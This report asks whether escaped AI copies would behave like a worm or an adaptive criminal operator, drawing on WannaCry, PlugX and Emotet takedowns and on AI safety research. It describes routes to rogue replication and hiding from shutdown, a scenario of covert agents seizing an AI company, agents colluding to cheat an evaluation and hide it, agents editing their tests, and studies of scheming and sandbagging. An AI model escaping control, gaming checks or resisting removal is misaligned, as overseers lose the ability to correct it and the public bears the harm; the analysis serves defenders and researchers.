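# Would escaped AI copies behave like a computer worm or like a criminal operator?

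## Worms, botnets and criminal operators: how each responds to removal

A rogue AI population is a large number of running copies of an AI system that no human controls and that can make or launch further copies. Nobody has publicly identified one. If one did appear, people would try to remove it, and they could draw on computer security's experience with worms and criminal operators. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help, traditionally using attack methods that its programmers fixed in advance. Cleaning up after a worm can take years, but the worm doesn't react to the cleanup. An operator is the person or group that runs malware (malicious software) for gain, watches what defenders do and changes tactics. Police who seize an operator's servers may face the same people again within the year. Escaped AI copies could resemble either, or fall somewhere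 between, and a sensible removal plan depends on which.

The AI systems in this report are language models that work as agents, carrying out tasks in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model itself is a file of learned numbers, called its weights. Some developers publish this file so that anyone can download and run the model, which is then said to have "open weights". Others keep the file on their own servers and sell access. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Each running agent is a copy, or instance, and several can run from the same weights at once.

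### How a worm spreads

The WannaCry worm struck on 12 May 2017. Each running copy picked internet addresses at random and tried to connect on port 445, which Windows machines use for sharing files. If a machine answered and had a particular flaw, the copy sent it an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to run commands the owner never allowed. The exploit installed and started a new copy of WannaCry, which then began picking addresses too. WannaCry was also ransomware, meaning that it encrypted the owner's files and demanded payment. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's public spending watchdog, put its reach at more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other health services.

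Such an infection grows if each infected machine infects more than one other, on average, before someone cleans it or switches it off, and shrinks if the average is below one. Defenders can lower that average without knowing anything about who wrote the malware. Microsoft had released a patch, an update that closes the flaw, two months before the attack, according to the security company Sophos. Every infected health service organisation was running a version of Windows that was unpatched or that Microsoft no longer supported, and the National Audit Office noted that properly managed firewalls would have protected even these organisations.

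The researcher Marcus Hutchins halted WannaCry by luck on the day of the outbreak. In MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), he describes running a sample in a test environment, seeing it try to reach an unregistered web domain, and registering the domain, as he routinely did in his job. The program tried to connect to this domain before locking anything, and exited if the connection succeeded. Hutchins suspected that the check was a clumsy protection against researchers. Some analysis environments answer every web lookup, so an answer from a nonexistent domain would show that the program was running in one. But every copy of WannaCry checked the same domain, so registering it once shut down every new infection that could reach it.

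MalwareTech also warned that the attackers could delete the check and try again. New versions with new domains appeared within days, and researchers registered those domains too. After that, the attackers seem to have stopped.

The WannaCry worm kept spreading despite its kill switch. *The WannaCry hangover* (Sophos, 2019) counted more than 4.3 million attempts to spread it in August 2019 alone, all against machines that Sophos protected. By then, more than 12,000 variants were in circulation. Virtually all were too damaged to encrypt anything but could still copy themselves onto unpatched computers. Sophos analyzed 2,725 variants, and every one contained some way around the kill switch.

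Sophos attributes that last figure to one or more people changing the code after the first attack. A copy with the original check exits when it reaches the live domain, while a copy with the bypass keeps spreading, so after a year or two nearly all detected copies have the bypass. This can look as if the worm had learned to beat its countermeasure. Ten variants made up two-thirds of the detections in the sample, which fits a handful of edits that happened to spread well. The intact original appeared only 40 times, few enough that researchers' own tests could account for it.

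### How a botnet takes orders

A botnet is a set of hijacked machines controlled remotely. The malware on each machine holds the address of a command server, contacts it at intervals and carries out the instructions it receives, such as downloading another program or sending a batch of emails. This lets the botnet's owner change what the machines do without reinfecting them, which the author of a simple worm cannot do.

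But the command server also gives defenders something to seize. In a takedown, police or companies coordinate to seize or cut off the infrastructure that malware relies on. They often use a sinkhole, a server that receives the traffic meant for the criminals' own. Hutchins did this for a living, and had registered several thousand control domains in the year before WannaCry. His routine was to find a domain that a botnet relied on and nobody currently held, register it and point it at a sinkhole, use the incoming connections to count and warn the victims, and then study the code for a way to disable the botnet.

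The PlugX malware formed a botnet that its owners later abandoned. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* attributes the version behind this botnet to Mustang Panda, a hacking group that prosecutors say the Chinese government paid. The malware was also a worm that spread on USB drives, so it could reach machines with no network connection. All the samples that researchers had found contacted one internet address. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) describes how the two researchers took ownership of that address in September 2023. The French security firm Sekoia paid $7 for it, Security Affairs reported.

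Almost four years had passed since the worm's launch, and the operators no longer had any control over it. Yet over the next six months more than 2.5 million internet addresses connected to the sinkhole, and between 90,000 and 100,000 still did so every day, according to SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses*. (Addresses are only a rough guide to machines: one laptop can use many in six months, and a whole office can share one.)

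Removal met no resistance. The malware had a built-in command to delete itself, which anyone who held the address could send. French police and Sekoia led an international operation that used this command. The FBI tested the command, obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024, and by 3 January 2025 had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. Accepting commands this way was also dangerous because, as Aimé and Meslay pointed out, anyone else who got hold of the server could have sent the infected machines any command.

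A self-copying program with no strategy can persist for years across much of the world without countering any defence. PlugX lasted because the owners of infected computers mostly didn't know about it, and WannaCry because people put off updates. If investigators find AI copies still running long after a first attempt to remove them, that survival alone will therefore be poor evidence of strategy. It will matter much more whether the copies changed their behaviour in response to the attempt, and whether a person made that change for them.

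### What an operator adds

Emotet began in 2014 as a banking Trojan, a program that poses as something harmless and steals bank details. Its operators later built a business breaking into computers, mostly through infected Word documents sent by email, and selling the access to other gangs, who used it for data theft or ransomware. They also paid attention to what worked. According to Haas, an analyst at the email security firm Cofense, they regularly stopped sending spam for weeks or months and used the time to update the machines they already controlled. They stole victims' email threads and used them to write convincing replies to the victims' contacts. To get past filters, they hid the malware in password-protected archives and on hacked legitimate websites.

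On 27 January 2021 authorities announced that they had taken over the Emotet network from the inside. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) listed agencies from eight countries and described several hundred servers, some of which made the network harder to take down; Paganini's *Operation Reacharound* (2021) put the number at 700 or more. Investigators redirected the infected machines to police-run servers. Police also arrested two people they believed were important to the gang's operation, and on 25 April a German-led clean-up removed the malware from victims' computers, as NetSec.News reported. A participant quoted in ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET* was sure the setback would last, because the team had found and seized the gang's backups and "it’s going to be very hard for them to recover".

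That operation would very likely have finished off a worm, but Emotet returned on 15 November 2021. Researchers who had helped to map the old network saw new command servers come online after about ten months of silence, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021). The gang returned through another botnet, TrickBot, according to the title of Acronis' *Emotet reappears on the back of TrickBot* (2021), so it did not have to start from a single machine. TrickBot's operators had earlier profited from Emotet's services.

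The takedown removed the servers, the backups and the infections, and it delayed the operation's return by most of a year. But some of the operators were still at large. Unlike the malware, they knew how the business worked and whom to ask for help, and they could watch what the police had done, rebuild, change their tools and recruit partners.

### What would count as a rogue AI population

During 2026 the words "escaped" and "rogue" came to cover very different events. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, separates four of them:

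- **Breaking in:** an AI system gains access to a computer system that it has no permission to use, by technical means or by trickery, much as human hackers do.
- **Breaking out:** an AI system gets past the limits of the environment in which its developers confined it.
- **Full escape:** an AI system gets away from its developers' control altogether.
- **Insider infiltration:** an AI system turns the access it has inside an organisation against that organisation.

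By October 2026, when Sourbut wrote, the first two had happened. The other two "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby". One event can belong to more than one type. In the year's best-known incident, summarised in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*, two OpenAI models left a restricted test environment and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that models the UK's AI Security Institute was testing tried to trick people into inserting malware into an open-source software project.

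A rogue AI population needs machines to run on and a way to replace the copies that defenders delete. An agent that reaches the internet from a test environment does not by itself form one, and it may still be running on its developer's computers, where staff can switch it off. A rogue insider does not form one either, and it may likewise depend on the organisation it is working against. Researchers use the term autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) for the ability to acquire resources, make working copies and cope with new obstacles without human help. A full escape could start a population, but not if the stolen copy never made another. A person could also start one by deliberately running open-weight copies and then losing control of them.

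As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of AI copies sustaining themselves outside human control. In *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, Miner (2026) sorted the year's headlines at the end of November into a breach of containment (the OpenAI case), a misconfigured evaluation, a problem of trust between a coding tool and its host machine, and a controlled study using a decoy. None of the four involved self-sustaining copies.

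Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the means of detecting a loss of control have fallen behind what AI systems can do. The PlugX case gives this some support. Sekoia could count the infected machines only because they all connected to the same address, and a small population of AI copies with no common address could not be counted that way.

### Adapting to a target and adapting to a defender

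Adapting to a target means working out how to get onto an unfamiliar machine or run on it. Adapting to a defender means noticing a countermeasure and changing plans in response. Emotet's operators did both, while WannaCry did neither in any useful sense.

Software can now find new ways into machines without a person directing it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental worm that uses a language model to devise a separate attack for each machine it meets, so patching one flaw no longer stops it. Defenders have many more weaknesses to close, but their plan for closing them stays good as long as nothing is watching them carry it out. The order and timing of each step matter more when a half-finished takedown can alert an adversary who is watching, which is why the Emotet operation tried to take the servers and the backups together.

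Adapting to a defender requires a change of plan that depends on what the defender did and that nobody wrote out beforehand. Emotet's code changed its form each time it ran, which made it harder for antivirus programs to recognise, and some botnets switch to new control domains on a schedule that an algorithm sets. The developers certainly had defenders in mind when they wrote these features, but the programs would behave the same way if nobody were pursuing them. WannaCry's domain check is a slightly harder case because it did respond to its surroundings, but it had only one fixed response, which ended the attack.

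It will sometimes be hard to tell from outside whether an AI agent is adapting to its target or to a defender. Suppose a defender revokes a password that an escaped copy is using, and the copy tries another. If the copy treats the failure as one more technical fault, it is still only adapting to the target. If it infers that someone has detected it, and moves elsewhere before the next password fails, it is adapting to the defender. Both responses might come from the same general skill at solving problems, so a system capable of the first may well be capable of the second. Whether it would tend to do so unprompted is a question of propensity, and an experiment in which researchers instruct a model to spread measures capability, which is what the model can do if it tries.

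Five features would determine how closely an escaped population resembles a worm or a criminal operator. The first is capability, especially the ability to replicate on defended machines. The second is coordination, because when one copy notices a countermeasure, the others can use that information only if it reaches them. The third is stable goals, because a plan to outlast a takedown would be lost if new copies did not share the goals of those they replaced. The fourth is situational awareness, which is a system's knowledge of what it is, where it runs, whether someone is testing it and who may act against it. Without it, a copy cannot distinguish an attempt to remove it from a technical fault. The fifth is access to compute and money, because an AI copy cannot act without hardware to run on, whereas Emotet's gang could stay silent for ten months and then return.

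## Two predictions about escaped AI copies

There is no rogue AI population to study, so both predictions rest on chains of premises. People who expect an adaptive operator reason mostly from what a capable agent could do with money and a way to hide, while those who expect something close to a worm reason mostly from the conditions in which escaped copies would have to run.

### The case for an adaptive operator

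METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do without supervision, set out a detailed version of the operator prediction in November 2024. Its rogue replication threat model has four stages. First, models get beyond their developers' control because a company publishes the weights, somebody steals them or a model copies itself out. The agents then get money or hardware. They use these resources to run more copies, which bring in money to run still more. Finally, they resist shutdown by scattering and hiding the machines they run on. METR looked for a barrier that would stop this process and found none it considered decisive.

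METR considered business email compromise as a source of income for rogue agents. In this fraud, criminals pose as a colleague or supplier and talk someone into redirecting a payment. METR estimated that rogue agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took 5% of that market. Much of the work is writing convincing emails, which language models do well, but the proceeds still have to pass through bank accounts that somebody opened.

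Copies can fund their own growth if they earn more than they cost to run. If a copy costs $1 an hour and earns $1.10, a hundred copies clear $10 an hour, which pays for ten more before the new ones earn anything. If each earns only 90 cents an hour, the population shrinks unless it finds free hardware. As with a worm, growth depends on whether a ratio is above or below one, but here the ratio depends on prices and wages as well as on unpatched machines.

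The agents would next have to buy computing power without a legal identity. METR thought that shell companies would get past basic identity checks. Otherwise, agents could buy gaming graphics cards at retail. METR estimated that these cards made up about 10% of the computing power then available for running AI models. AI safety researchers had argued over the same point in an online debate earlier in 2024. Those who thought rogue agents would be hard to stop suggested that agents could pay people to buy cards in shops, receive deliveries through intermediaries, or set up a fake AI start-up to make the purchases. One participant reported having just rented three servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, without any identity check.

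This population would act like a criminal operator, rather than a worm, at the stage where it resists shutdown. METR imagined a decentralised network of hidden computing clusters. After talking to specialists, it concluded that agents could probably hide most of the clusters by competently using known anonymity techniques. Participants in the 2024 debate pictured dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with enough skilled labour to work out its own security, so that a mistake in one would not expose the rest. They pointed out that governments have struggled to eliminate insurgent groups and hacker networks completely, even with great effort.

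The authorities would also have to decide to act. Removing every copy would require dozens of countries to cooperate, or hacking into computers in other countries. One participant knew of no law that forbids an AI system from running without an owner, and doubted that governments would make a major effort against agents that seemed to be causing no trouble. On this view, a population of copies might survive for years longer by avoiding conspicuous harm, much as Emotet's operators went quiet for weeks at a time.

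Defenders of this view claimed only that rogue agents of roughly human ability might be difficult to shut down *completely*, even if the world made a concerted effort. They did not expect the agents to hold even 5% of the world's AI chips, and they expected the agents' situation to worsen as governments took more care over who bought new chips.

METR nevertheless gave rogue replication lower priority than other threats. Sceptics in the earlier debate had already argued in general terms for ranking it lower. They expected developers to have far more computing power than any escaped population, so the escaped copies would fall further behind each year. Companies would meanwhile be deploying millions of other copies on sensitive work such as AI research, and some of those might have goals that their developers never intended. The sceptics concluded that an AI system that wanted influence would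 do better to stay inside the company. They added that researchers had first proposed autonomous replication and adaptation mainly as a benchmark, a set of skills that was easier to test than the dangers it stood for, and that people had since come to treat those skills as the danger itself.

That argument is about how much escaped copies matter, not how they would behave. Someone could accept all of it and still expect the police to face something like the gang behind Emotet.

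### Cotra's argument from the pace of change

METR's model described agents that did not yet exist. In August 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, argued that real agents had become much closer to that description. She had just helped to investigate the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

Cotra compared the July incident with the misbehaviour on public record six months earlier. Typically, a single agent had edited the tests meant to check its work, or opened an answer file it was not supposed to see. In July, more than a thousand agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart worked together for days to cheat an evaluation and hide the cheating. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra describes coordinating agents that told others to hold or proceed, and agents that risked failing their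 own tasks to gather information for the rest.

Cotra judged this to be more than halfway from the earlier cases to a full AI takeover that would begin with the AI company itself. After another jump of similar size, in which agents became more numerous, cooperative, ambitious and deceptive, they might try hard to keep a "rogue deployment" going. This is a group of agents running covertly and persistently on the company's own computers. She thought frontier agents, the most capable of their time, would probably be able to set one up within six months, by about February 2027.

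She argues that the hidden agents would then weaken the systems that could detect them. The company, unaware of the agents, would keep supplying computing power and training better models. The agents would recruit these newer models, which would be better at hiding the group. As staff handed over more of their work to AI, the group would gain control of the company's operations and the development of its next systems. If governments and armed forces depended on those systems by then, the group might be able to seize power.

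The forecast extrapolates from two points, and Cotra's measures of progress are judgements that nobody has quantified. It also describes what Sourbut calls insider infiltration. The company pays for the electricity, so these agents never have to commit fraud or rent servers to keep running, which is the kind of survival METR spent the most effort on. An agent could be very good at hiding inside OpenAI but unable to run a shell company.

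Her argument does support the operator prediction about behaviour. The July agents researched how the evaluation would be scored and planned around a check they expected, which is close to adapting to a defender. But OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the agents had no real countermeasure to respond to. Cotra also noted that they made little effort to deceive human investigators because they were concentrating on the automated scorer. She thought they could easily have deceived the investigators if that had been their focus.

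### The case for something close to a worm

The worm prediction is compatible with everything Cotra reports about the best agents. It mainly claims that agents able to behave like a criminal operator would not be the ones that spread. Four premises from different writers support it. The last two are inferences from how networks and software usually behave, and there is no escaped population to check them against.

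**Scarce hardware favours small models.** A frontier model is too big for most computers. One rough calculation from the 2024 debate assumed a model of about 10 terabytes and spread it over twenty servers, each with eight H100 chips and about 640 gigabytes of chip memory. It concluded that ordinary data-centre connections between the servers would probably be just fast enough. Such servers are valuable and can be rented out by the hour, so their owners have good reason to notice when someone else is using them. A company that found its data centre openly taken over could switch everything off, wipe it and start again. One sceptic forecast in 2026 that rogue agents would never hold more than 1% of the computing power used to run AI.

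Small models can run almost anywhere. The experimental worm that Guan and colleagues built ran open-weight models on the machines it took over. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, suggest that small models may be months away from spreading slowly across cheap household devices, with no central point to shut off. If escaped copies end up mostly on unmonitored hardware, most of them will be small models, which are worse at strategy than larger ones.

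Buying better hardware would be hard because of competition. A legitimate business can run the same model, sell the same services, and let its agents rent more servers as demand grows. If many businesses do this, the price of AI labour falls towards the cost of computing power, and the profit that was supposed to fund the growth of METR's agents disappears. An escaped copy also has extra costs, such as intermediaries and anonymous payment. That would leave it with crime, where legitimate competitors don't push the price down, or with stealing hardware, which leads back to poorly guarded machines.

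Small models keep improving, so this premise may weaken with time. Sceptics reply that defenders will have even better models, and that a system should be safe from small models once one frontier model has attacked it and another has repaired it. This assumes that the owners of ordinary systems will have them tested and repaired in this way. A commenter on *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here*, a 2026 forum post about the experiment by Guan and colleagues, guessed that about half of American organisations were weak enough to fall to a worm with a library of known exploits. Such a worm would need little skill at planning its attacks.

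**Selection favors copying.** Copies that leave more surviving copies become more common, whatever else they do. A copy that spends time earning money, studying the police or preparing for a takedown has less time to replicate, so the descendants of one that replicates at every opportunity may soon outnumber its own. The only overall goal of the agents in the experiment was already to copy themselves, so *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here* calls them pure replicators. Another writer argued in 2026 that an evolving population of rogue agents would follow local incentives and so be nearly incapable of long-term coordinated scheming, unless a single group came to dominate everywhere.

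Selection certainly favours whatever gets copied. The claim that fast copying would beat patient planning is only an inference, and whether it holds depends on what destroys the copies. If defenders mostly find the copies that use a lot of processor time, quieter ones will survive. According to the same post, a worm could work at off-peak hours and limit its own use of the machine, but it would then spread more slowly and give defenders longer to find it. A fixed rule could produce this behaviour without any copy having a plan.

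The post also considers agents that try to improve their own harnesses whenever they copy themselves. Changes that helped copies survive would spread, so the population could get better at surviving even if no copy understood why. Investigators would then see more and more copies that withstood a given countermeasure, as Sophos did with WannaCry's kill switch, and might mistake this for strategy. The sceptics of 2024 thought such evolution would be much slower than deliberate design. The researcher whose warning had started the debate agreed, but expected open-source developers to speed up the evolution by making models smaller and easier to run anywhere.

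**Copies may lack a reliable shared channel.** The July agents could find one another because they all had access to the same store of software packages. Copies scattered over strangers' computers would have no such shared store, and firewalls would block many of them from receiving messages. They could agree on a meeting place in advance, but a defender who captured one copy could read the address or watch where the copy connected, and then seize the meeting place or listen in, as Sekoia did with PlugX.

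This may underrate how many places there are to leave a message. Any website that lets strangers post text can serve as a noticeboard, and the July agents made theirs out of a tool meant for something else. But a channel that works for five days inside one company's network is much easier to keep running than one that has to survive a police operation.

**Identical copies share weaknesses.** WannaCry's kill switch worked because every intact copy ran the same check. Copies of an AI model have the same weights and often the same harness, so a trick that makes one of them stop, reveal its location or accept a false instruction has a good chance of working on others. *Personality Self-Replicators*, another forum post from 2026, gives some evidence that this is true of harnesses. It reports that many hacks emerged against OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness, and lists such flaws as one possible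 way to shut agents down.

Copies with the same weights can still behave differently. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and two copies with different histories can respond differently to the same message. A flaw in the harness disappears once someone patches it, and some harnesses can switch to a different model altogether. Still, the members of a human gang differ more from the start than these copies do, and it is hard to imagine a single message that would have disabled all of Emotet's operators.

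If all four premises hold, defenders could clean up the copies much as they would a worm, by patching the machines, scanning for infections, and finding and exploiting the common flaw. The cleanup might still take years, and the copies could do a lot of damage in the meantime.

### Copying the instructions and leaving the model behind

*Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents that can replicate without bringing their own model, contrary to the assumption behind the worm case. An OpenClaw agent's character and aims are in a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all. The harness is free to download, and the model runs on the servers of whichever AI company the agent's owner pays. To replicate, the agent only has to copy the text files to another server, install the harness there and start it. In the post's harmless example, an owner tells her agent to copy itself. While she sleeps, it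 uses her login to rent a cloud server, copies its files across and starts a second agent with the same personality.

Model weights can run to a terabyte, about a million times the size of even a large bundle of such files. Developers also guard their weights, whereas nobody guards a text file. The post therefore places these agents between computer viruses, which copy themselves easily but cannot adapt, and large models, which can adapt but have trouble copying themselves. An agent that copies only its instructions can copy itself easily and adapt, so the post expects such agents to appear sooner than escaped models, at a lower level of skill.

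Such an agent depends on several other parties, and each of them can cut it off:

- The hosting company can shut down the server. This works for an agent on an ordinary host on the open web, and much less well for one on a distributed network without a single owner.
- The AI company can refuse to serve it. The agent may then disguise its requests, or move to another provider or an open-weight model.
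- Payment firms can freeze its funds. Card payments are fairly easy to stop, but an agent that uses cryptocurrency may be able to change tokens faster than anyone can shut them down.
- Researchers can exploit a flaw in the harness, at least until its developers patch it.

According to the post, removing an agent would range from simple in the easiest cases to very difficult if the agent has distributed hosting and an open-weight model. The post predicts harms like those of ordinary viruses, such as scams, spam and wasted computing power, and describes weight theft by an advanced model as much more serious. It also recommends acting early, because the agents' text files can change as they spread and the versions that are harder to remove will survive.

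The AI company's control over its model matters most for the two predictions. An agent that uses a frontier model through the company's servers doesn't need its own hardware to run the model, and it could plan like a criminal operator. But the company can read every request the agent sends and refuse to answer. If the agent escapes that control by switching to an open-weight model, somebody has to supply the hardware, and the case for small models applies again.

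### A forecast for November 2026

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario of rapid AI progress. A later variant, the Rogue Replication Timeline, gives escaped copies a much larger role and predicts about 100,000 of them by November 2026. That forecast is specific enough to compare with what people have reported so far.

The numbers in public reports are far below that number. Sourbut still considered full escape hypothetical on 9 October, and Miner found no self-sustaining copies in the four stories reviewed at the end of November.

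A hundred thousand working copies would probably have been noticed, because people would have complained about slow machines and unexplained bills, and somebody would have traced the cause. A language model uses a great deal of computing power whenever it runs, and a copy that uses a model on another machine produces a lot of network traffic. PlugX went uncounted for years, but it did very little on each machine. A few dozen careful copies, or a larger number lying dormant, would be much easier to miss.

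If no such population exists, that counts against the forecast speed, but it hardly favours either prediction about behaviour. A worm and an operator both need a first copy that can keep itself going, and nobody has reported one. Open-weight agents may still be unable to complete all the stages outside a laboratory. Or they may be able to but have no tendency to try, and nobody has yet set them going on purpose. These explanations lead to very different expectations for 2027, because in the second case a person could set them going in an afternoon. One commenter on *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here* gave a 20% chance that worms like the experimental one would appear in the wild by the end of 2026, and an 80% chance by the end of 2027.

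### Where the two sides part

The disagreement comes down to what each side expects of the five features.

| Feature | If the copies resemble an operator | If they resemble a worm |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The copies that spread can also earn, hide and rebuild | The copies that spread can break in and replicate, and do little else well |
| Coordination | News of a countermeasure reaches the other copies in time to help | Each copy is on its own, or relies on a channel that defenders can seize |
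| Stable goals | New copies carry on a plan that outlasts the old ones | Selection leaves little except the tendency to copy |
| Situational awareness | A copy can tell that someone is trying to remove it | A copy treats removal as one more technical fault |
| Compute and money | Reserves let the population wait, move or start again | Copies depend on whatever machine they are on, and stop when they lose it |

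The available hardware limits the size of the model, and a smaller model will usually be worse at planning and at working out who is after it. Coordination depends less on hardware and model size. A few hundred capable copies that cannot reach one another would be like many small-time criminals who have never met. Each might evade the police for a while, but none would learn from another's arrest. Small models with a dependable channel would be closer to a botnet whose owner has left, because they could pass on a warning but could not work out much of a response.

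## The objection that treating AI as a strategic adversary is premature

Both predictions assume that it makes sense to ask whether escaped copies would plan against the people removing them. Some researchers and security experts think it is too early to ask. They often combine three claims. The first is that there is little good evidence of AI systems behaving strategically, meaning that they choose actions to advance a goal while taking into account what other people will do. The second is that behaviour that looks strategic has a simpler explanation, such as an instruction in the system's prompt. The third is that talk of an AI adversary draws effort away from ordinary computer security. These claims need separate answers because someone could find the evidence of strategic behaviour convincing and still want to spend the money on patching.

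### How good is the evidence?

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Its twelve authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend, and the operator prediction requires something close to this.

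The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Her observers recorded such feats without asking how often they would happen by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace had high hopes for his own chimp, Nim, but he documented every session and studied the recordings. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. One of Nim's "sentences" was a 16-sign jumble of requests for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published.

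Summerfield and colleagues think AI researchers are fond of anecdotes in the same way. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and had pretended to be blind. People who retold the story often left out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had browsed the web for the model because it could not do so itself.

Critics also complain that these studies lack control conditions, which are versions of an experiment that remove the suspected cause to see whether the effect goes away. In one study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers instructed a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did, as would a model that simply follows instructions. Studies of shutdown resistance often give a model two conflicting orders, such as to solve as many problems as possible and to shut itself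 down. A model might waver in the same way if it were told to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better, and nobody would consider that a threat to humanity.

The critics also complain that nobody had specified what would count as evidence of scheming, so researchers relied on recognizing it when they saw it. They object, too, to describing the results with words like "know" and "pretend". One paper concluded that models often know when someone is testing them, because they could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. In the critics' view, this doesn't show that a model knows it is being tested, just as sorting indoor photographs from outdoor ones doesn't show that a program knows whether its own computer is indoors.

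Summerfield and colleagues wanted better experiments because they took the risk of scheming seriously. They didn't conclude that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models. They also rejected the idea that catastrophic stakes justify a lower standard of evidence. They are right that the stakes shouldn't change what we believe, but a decision depends on the stakes as well as the probability, so a police force can reasonably plan for an adversary that it thinks will probably never appear.

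Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, supplied many of the missing controls. Most of them worked at the institute that had made the critique, and they drew on it. They built 11 simulated settings, mostly workplaces, that gave a model an opportunity for "unsanctioned behaviour", meaning action on its own initiative against people's norms or intentions. In one, an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive can suppress one recommending that the company stop using the assistant. In another, an AI security analyst can fail to report that an AI system has copied itself out.

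The researchers varied 12 details of these settings independently and at random. They called six of the details strategic, because a system working towards a goal ought to care about them:

- whether the prompt gives the model a goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what people want
- whether the model faces replacement or restriction
- whether people will review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned action would achieve its purpose
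- whether the model's written reasoning is private

The six non-strategic details were instructions to avoid misbehaviour, instructions to act independently or to consult people, advice on how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the label on the section where the model writes its reasoning.

They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models and fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each detail multiplies the odds of unsanctioned behaviour. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so going from 1% to 2% and going from 33% to 50% both roughly double them.) They then measured how much the strategic details improved the regression's fit to the data by themselves (A), how much the non-strategic details did by themselves (B), and how much all twelve did together (C). The strategic share of the explanation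 is

(A − B + C) / 2C.

The strategic share is the average of what the strategic details explain alone (A) and what they add to the others (C − B), divided by the total (C). If A were 60, B 50 and C 100, the strategic share would be 55%.

The actual share was slightly over half. For most of the 17 models with conclusive data, it fell between 30% and 70%, and it showed no clear trend with capability. Strategic considerations therefore seem to affect what models do, but the results give no reason to expect models to become more strategic simply by becoming more capable. The newest models tested, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are older than those in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, so the pattern may have changed since.

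The division into strategic and non-strategic was a judgement call, as Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge, and a sceptic could draw it differently. Three of the four details with the largest effects were instructions in the prompt to pursue a goal, avoid misbehaviour, or act independently. The fourth was a conflict of goals, and more capable models were more sensitive to it. Some of that sensitivity may be harmless. In a scenario about a rushed purchase of computer chips, the Claude 4.5 models often failed to send an email the user had requested, but they stopped to ask the user for clarification.

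Whether an action would work is the most relevant detail for predicting how escaped copies would respond to removal. Emotet's operators rebuilt their servers because the servers would make money again, and presumably would not have rebuilt them otherwise. In the experiment, whether the unsanctioned action could succeed made little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues took this as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences and were responding more to prominent features of the story. They added that this detail was often subtler than the others, so the models may not have registered it.

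The scenarios were also far from natural. The first versions typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers had to adjust them until some appeared. They made the adjustments on random combinations of details to avoid accidentally favouring the strategic ones, but this couldn't make the scenarios typical of ordinary use. Some models also produced text saying that they were probably in a test.

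The incidents of summer 2026 are the obvious reply to this objection, because nobody staged them to demonstrate misbehaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology stressed in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) that no one had specifically authorised the agents' actions against real systems. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours wrote in *'Warning shots' for AI* that events were now confirming arguments that had once been theoretical.

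The Hugging Face incident answers the complaint that misbehaviour appears only in contrived stories, but it does less to answer the complaint about missing experimental controls. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions, a far fuller record than an anecdote, but they all came from one event. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their hacking ability, according to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, and the event alone can't show how much that mattered. Outsiders also had trouble checking the companies' accounts at first. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the computer scientist James Mickens called the accounts plausible but hard to verify. The later investigation by METR and Redwood Research removed some of that doubt.

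The July incident is weakest as evidence about removing escaped copies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the models' weights stayed on OpenAI's own hardware throughout. The incident showed that agents would cross boundaries to complete a task, but not what they would do if someone were trying to find them.

### Simpler explanations

The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in July that "AIs aren't going rogue". In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* he blamed OpenAI for being careless with an unpredictable system. At the end of August, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, he explained that an agent is a fairly simple program running in a loop. It asks a language model what to do next, follows the answer, adds the result to its prompt and asks again. After thousands of rounds, he argued, the original aim is likely to become garbled,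 as in a game of telephone.

Newport also distrusted the most alarming evidence, which came from the models' written reasoning. Studies have found that this reasoning can be a plausible justification unrelated to how the model reached its answer. Other research suggests that models are more likely to produce science-fiction stories about rebellious machines when a prompt mentions that they are AI systems, because their training data contains many such stories.

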